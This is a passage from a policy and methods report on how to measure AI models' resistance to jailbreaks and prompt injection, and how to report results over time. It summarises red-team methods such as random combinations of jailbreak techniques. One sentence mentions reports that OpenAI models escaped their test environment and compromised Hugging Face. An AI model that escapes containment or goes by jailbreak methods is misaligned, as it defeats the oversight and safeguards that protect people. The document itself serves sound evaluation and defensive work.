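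Testers can also lose access to models, which interrupts a series of tests. In September 2026, Anthropic kept its newest restricted model, Claude Mythos 5.1, out of the UK institute's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Tests after a release can partly fill such a gap, but they may cover different safeguards.

Developers can change a model without announcing it, so a single test result may go out of date. When Grok 4.20 scored 89.6 on F5's index, far above the 17.9 that Grok 3 had once scored, F5 couldn't tell whether xAI had changed the model permanently or only rewritten its system prompt. Small changes are much harder to detect than one this large. With 200 requests in each of two rounds, testers have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the attack success rate from 10% to 20%, but only about a 10% chance of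 detecting a rise from 10% to 12%. Even if nothing changes, twelve independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Testers should therefore repeat a test that gives a surprising result before announcing that a model has got worse.

Anchor sets leak more as testers use them, even if testers keep them private. To measure the effect, testers can divide the set at random into ten parts, for example, and start using one new part each year. If the ASR is 5% on the parts already in use and 15% on the new one, the new part gives the better estimate, and the gap shows how much the old parts understate the ASR. Gray Swan has taken the simpler step of giving its revised test of indirect prompt injection a new version number, 2.0. Readers can then see that scores from different versions may not be comparable, but testers can connect the two series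 only if they test some models on both versions.

Cost is the most serious objection to the full design. If a tester adds one model per round and reruns every earlier one, ten rounds require 55 model tests instead of 10. If the tester reruns only the previous model and two downloadable ones alongside the new model, each round requires at most four tests, or about 40 in total. Even 40 tests are expensive when they use adaptive attacks or human raters. Ford and colleagues needed more than 82,000 ratings for two rounds, and AI4I abandoned one of its attacks on Fable 5.1 because of the cost.

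A small anchor set with an automatic judge could run every month, with adaptive attacks and expert testing only at major releases. If money is short, it is better to test fewer new models and retest an old one. AI4I could have resolved its main uncertainty by attacking Fable 5 again with the newer attacking model, even on a random sample of the 7,826 goals.

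## What reporting, access and oversight would durable evaluation need?

AI4I stated which attacking model it used in each round, so readers could find the gap in its comparison of Claude models. Many published attack success rates (ASRs) come with too little information for readers to find such gaps.

### A minimum record for each score

A useful record would include the threat model that Chouldechova and colleagues describe, the counting rule, and practical details such as the version tested and the judge's error rates. The tester already knows most of this, so writing it down takes little work.

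The table shows such a record for one result from July 2026, the 63 universal jailbreaks that Timm and colleagues found on Grok 4.5 using random combinations of techniques.

| Entry | What FAR.AI reported | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Grok 4.5 through the developer's programming interface (API), high reasoning, up to 30,000 tokens per response | A dated version identifier and the temperature |
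| Safeguards | Whatever the developer runs on its API | Which filters were on |
| Date | Week of July 13, 2026 | |
| Attacker | Has public techniques and software to combine them, and can't revise an attack after a response | Whether the attacker can change the system prompt |
| Base requests | 360 goals in five domains, half of them rated by outside experts | Whether the developer had trained on the older dataset behind some of them |
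| Attacks | 1,000 random combinations of 67 techniques | Full wording, which FAR.AI withholds from the public |
| Counting rule | Success on 75% of 72 goals in at least one domain, after two screens | |
| Judge | GPT-5.4-mini, which missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless responses | Error rates on Grok 4.5 |
| Harmless requests | Outside the count | How many the model answers |
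| Result | 63 of 1,000 (95% interval: 5.0% to 8.0%) | |
| Interests and follow-up | Developers saw the full report before its release | Who funded the work, and what the developer changed afterwards |

FAR.AI discloses more than most testers, and some of the gaps are deliberate or outside its control. The most important gap is the missing error rates. People checked the judge's verdicts on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Only Gemini is also among the four models in the leaderboard's main comparison, so readers have to assume the judge is about as accurate on the other three as on their predecessors.

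The check also slightly favoured the judge. After a first comparison, the team re-examined only the responses on which the judge and the human labeller disagreed, so the review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

The entry for the attacker is incomplete because the methodology is ambiguous about what access the attacks require. One passage describes attacks that rewrite the system prompt or invent earlier turns of the conversation, which someone typing into a chat website usually can't do. According to another, the testers delivered every attack as a single user message, sometimes with scripted follow-ups. A developer can't tell which customers could carry out these attacks without knowing which description is right.

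A standard form would make such gaps easier to notice. NIST, the US government's standards agency, has drafted templates for documenting AI models and datasets, according to CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation*. A similar template for security tests could require testers to write "unknown" wherever they have no answer.

### What existing standards ask for

MLCommons comes closest to a single shared test. Goel, Parrish and colleagues, in *AILuminate Security*, introduced version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark, which uses the hazard categories and grading method of the general AILuminate safety benchmark. Its new measure is the resilience gap:

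resilience gap = safety score without attacks − safety score under attack

None of the 39 models that MLCommons tested scored as well under attack as without one. The gap between the two scores is a good measure of how much attacks weaken a model, but a poor way to choose a model. Suppose one model's score falls from 98 to 85 and another's from 60 to 55. The second has the smaller gap but is much less safe, so a tester should always publish both scores.

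MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* tests only English prompts in single-turn conversations. Its results don't name the systems tested, so a buyer can't look up a product. A grade of "Very Good" means somewhat better than a reference system, so a grade could change if MLCommons chose a different reference. MLCommons warns that its judges' error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions, and it planned a version 1.0 for early 2026.

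NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a voluntary draft guide published on January 30, 2026, describes good practice for choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results, but does not prescribe a particular test. NIST asked readers which of the practices are already established and which are only emerging, which suggests that the field is still unsettled. Another NIST report recommends a family of statistical models that often measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. It demonstrates them on 22 language models, using three tests of ability but no security tests.

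The nearest thing to international guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), has the same limitation. It comes from a network of nine countries and the European Union and builds on NIST's draft, but it excludes red teaming and safeguard testing, even automated tests of refusals. Some of its advice still applies to security testing. It recommends that evaluators always score outputs in the same way, but lets them vary the prompts when they want to find out the most a model can do. Security testers similarly need to find out the most an attacker can do. If an attack is poorly suited to a model, its failure is weak evidence that the model is secure, so testers have good reason to vary the attacks while keeping the scoring fixed.

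A model meets FAR.AI's Minimal Standard if no known or easily found version of the listed jailbreaks reliably gets it to give practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues argue that this is a fair minimum because several developers already use publicly described defences that meet it. The standard leaves the choice of defences to the developer.

Failing the test shows that a model lacks defences that its competitors have, but passing doesn't show that the model is secure. A government could therefore use the test to identify the weakest products, but not to certify the others as secure.

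Turning it into a legal rule would create two problems. First, the rule would have to define "reliably" with a number, and the leaderboard's 75% threshold would be easy to exploit. A developer could pass by reducing every jailbreak's success rate from 80% to 70%, but an attacker who tried twice would still succeed 91% of the time if the attempts were independent. Second, the standard depends on what the industry currently does, so if most developers weakened their safeguards, the minimum could fall too.

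### What outside testers need from developers

Testers need developers' help to complete the record. They can name a version only if the developer gives each version a stable name, and they can interpret a changed score only if they know what changed. A short public notice would have explained Grok 4.20's sudden improvement on F5's index. In such a notice, the developer could give the date and specify whether the model, filters or system prompt had changed, without explaining how a filter works.

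Testers also need access to models with and without their filters. SecureBio noticed the missing refusals in an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra only because it could test the model without its classifiers. But an unfiltered model is more dangerous to share, and test environments can fail to contain it. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It makes sense to give unfiltered access to a few vetted teams with secure facilities and let a larger group attack the finished product.

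A jailbreak test looks like abuse to a developer. An account that sends thousands of requests about nerve agents ought to attract attention, and the developer may close it or take legal action. Testers therefore need a written promise that the developer won't punish good-faith work or train on the test prompts. In return, they can agree to stay within a stated request limit, leave other users' data alone and keep successful attacks private. Without such a promise, testers may avoid the least cooperative developers, and their products would then be scrutinized least.

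Testers who find a successful attack need a private way to report it, which most leading developers still don't clearly offer. FAR.AI sent developers an unredacted copy of its leaderboard report before publishing a version without the operational details. Government bodies, AI safety institutes, other developers and established security researchers can request the full version by stating who they are and how they plan to use it. Sharing it among developers makes sense because some of the techniques worked across several models and domains.

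Disclosure helps developers repair their models, but it also reveals what the test contains. FAR.AI can partly avoid this problem by drawing another 1,000 combinations from its pool of more than 100 million, because almost none of these would have appeared before. The new combinations would still use the same 67 techniques, so the pool also needs new techniques from time to time.

### What the rules require in December 2026

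US developers' promises about audits are voluntary. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point commitment at the White House, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. (Later reports list SpaceX in place of xAI.) The commitment had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force.

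By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company that hires an auditor on December 31 will have met the hiring deadline even if the audit takes two years.

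The commitments also contain little about attackers. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That mainly describes a model misbehaving on its own. None of the five dated commitments mentions jailbreaks or prompt injection. The term "model safety" is broad enough for an auditor to test both, but a company could meet every deadline without anyone attacking its safeguards.

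The US government also has a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, which the White House finalised in August without disclosing the document, the measures it uses or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Keeping test prompts secret protects a test from contamination, but hiding the counting rule and the definition of success gives much less protection and prevents other testers from producing comparable results.

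Two people in the auditing business have criticised the lack of rules for auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market stops careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance services and could gain from stricter rules, but the concern is reasonable. If one firm charges $2 million for three months of expert attacks and another charges $100,000 to review documents, both clients can say they hired an external auditor.

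Publishing the minimum record would show that difference. A regulator could also test the auditors by giving each the same model with ten known weaknesses and publishing how many each one finds.

The European Union has asked for better evidence in more general terms, through its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers can follow the code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. According to NAAIMES, Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

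For a jailbreak test, internal validity would mean that the score reflects real jailbreaks rather than, say, the judge's mistakes. External validity would mean that the result holds for attackers outside the test, and reproducibility that another team can get the same result. FAR.AI's Grok result does fairly well on internal validity. It does less well on external validity because its attacker is artificial, and on reproducibility because the public can't see the exact attacks. These three requirements don't by themselves specify a set of attacks, a number of attempts or a pass mark, so two developers could meet them with tests whose results can't be compared.

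### One standard test or many different ones?

A single standard test would make results comparable. Buyers could rank products, regulators could set a pass mark, and small developers would know what to prepare for. A standard test would also prevent developers from choosing tests on which their models do well. With so many safety datasets available, a developer can run many tests and publish only the good results, without readers knowing about the others.

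The main argument against a single test is that developers would train for it. Gemini 2.5 Flash's results on AdvBench showed that a model can look perfect on a familiar test and fail on a reworded one. Any mistake in a universal test would also affect every score, and one test can't suit every product. In a draft framework from August, NIST favours customised assessments over "one-size-fits-all tests", according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

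Developers who had to pass a single test every year would learn its general style, even if a public body kept the questions secret. Supporters of a single test can propose such secrecy as a safeguard. NIST has started an evaluation programme that uses hidden data, initially for models that process images as well as text.

How much of a problem training for the test is depends on the test's purpose. Such training is mostly a good thing if the aim is to make every model resist well-known jailbreaks, provided that it also works on reworded versions. But it makes scores much less informative if the aim is to rank the strongest models or predict how they will fare against new attacks. A fixed test is therefore better suited to setting a minimum standard, and varied attacks are better for judging models that already meet it.

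### Common reporting with varied attacks

A mixed system would let testers choose their own attacks but require them all to publish the same types of information. Publishing the plan before the test and the result afterwards, whatever it is, would make it harder to hide bad scores.

Common reporting alone doesn't make the scores comparable, because one tester may simply attack harder. Testers can partly correct for this if they all include the same downloadable reference model, whose weights never change. Suppose that

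log-odds of success = strength of the attacks − resistance of the model

where the odds are the success rate divided by the failure rate. In an invented example, one tester gets an ASR of 20% on model A and 40% on the reference model. Another gets 10% on model B and 10% on the reference model. B has the lower ASR, but it is only as resistant as the reference model, while the odds of breaking A are 0.375 times the odds of breaking the reference model. By this estimate, the first tester's attacks would have succeeded about 40% of the time on B.

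The formula assumes that stronger attacks raise the odds equally for every model. Mitra's results for Gemma show how badly that assumption can fail when someone builds the attacks for one of the models. Using several reference models would make the adjustment more reliable than using one, and if they disagreed widely, readers would have reason not to trust it.

Testers also need a common way to check their judges. They could each run their own judge on a shared set of human-labelled responses and publish its error rates. The set would need regular additions of responses from new models. If everyone used the same judge instead, developers could learn what it misses, such as harmful text after an opening refusal.

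### Who would pay?

The automated part of the testing is cheap. FAR.AI's figures of $58 and $278 per universal jailbreak imply that it spent about $3,700 on random attacks against Grok 4.5 and $5,000 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. At $5,000 per model, testing seven models four times a year would cost $140,000 in usage charges. Salaries for the people who collect the techniques, write the software and check the judge would cost more, but a public agency or a charity could afford a basic programme.

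Adaptive attacks and expert teams are far more expensive, and developers are the obvious ones to pay for them because they profit from the models. Under the White House commitments, though, each company hires its own auditor. An auditor who depends on the company for next year's contract has a reason to search less thoroughly and to understate failures.

A better arrangement would have developers pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to their revenue, while an independent body chose the testers and guaranteed them several years of work. This would weaken the financial pressure on testers and pay for retesting old models, which developers have little commercial reason to fund. But whoever ran the fund would have a lot of power over which attacks and harms got attention. Spreading the money over several teams with different methods would limit that power, though the teams would duplicate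 some work.

Customers with enough business to offer could get the minimum record without waiting for a new law or an agreed standard. A bank or government department that buys access to a model can make the record a condition of the contract, and ask for notice whenever the developer changes the model or its filters.
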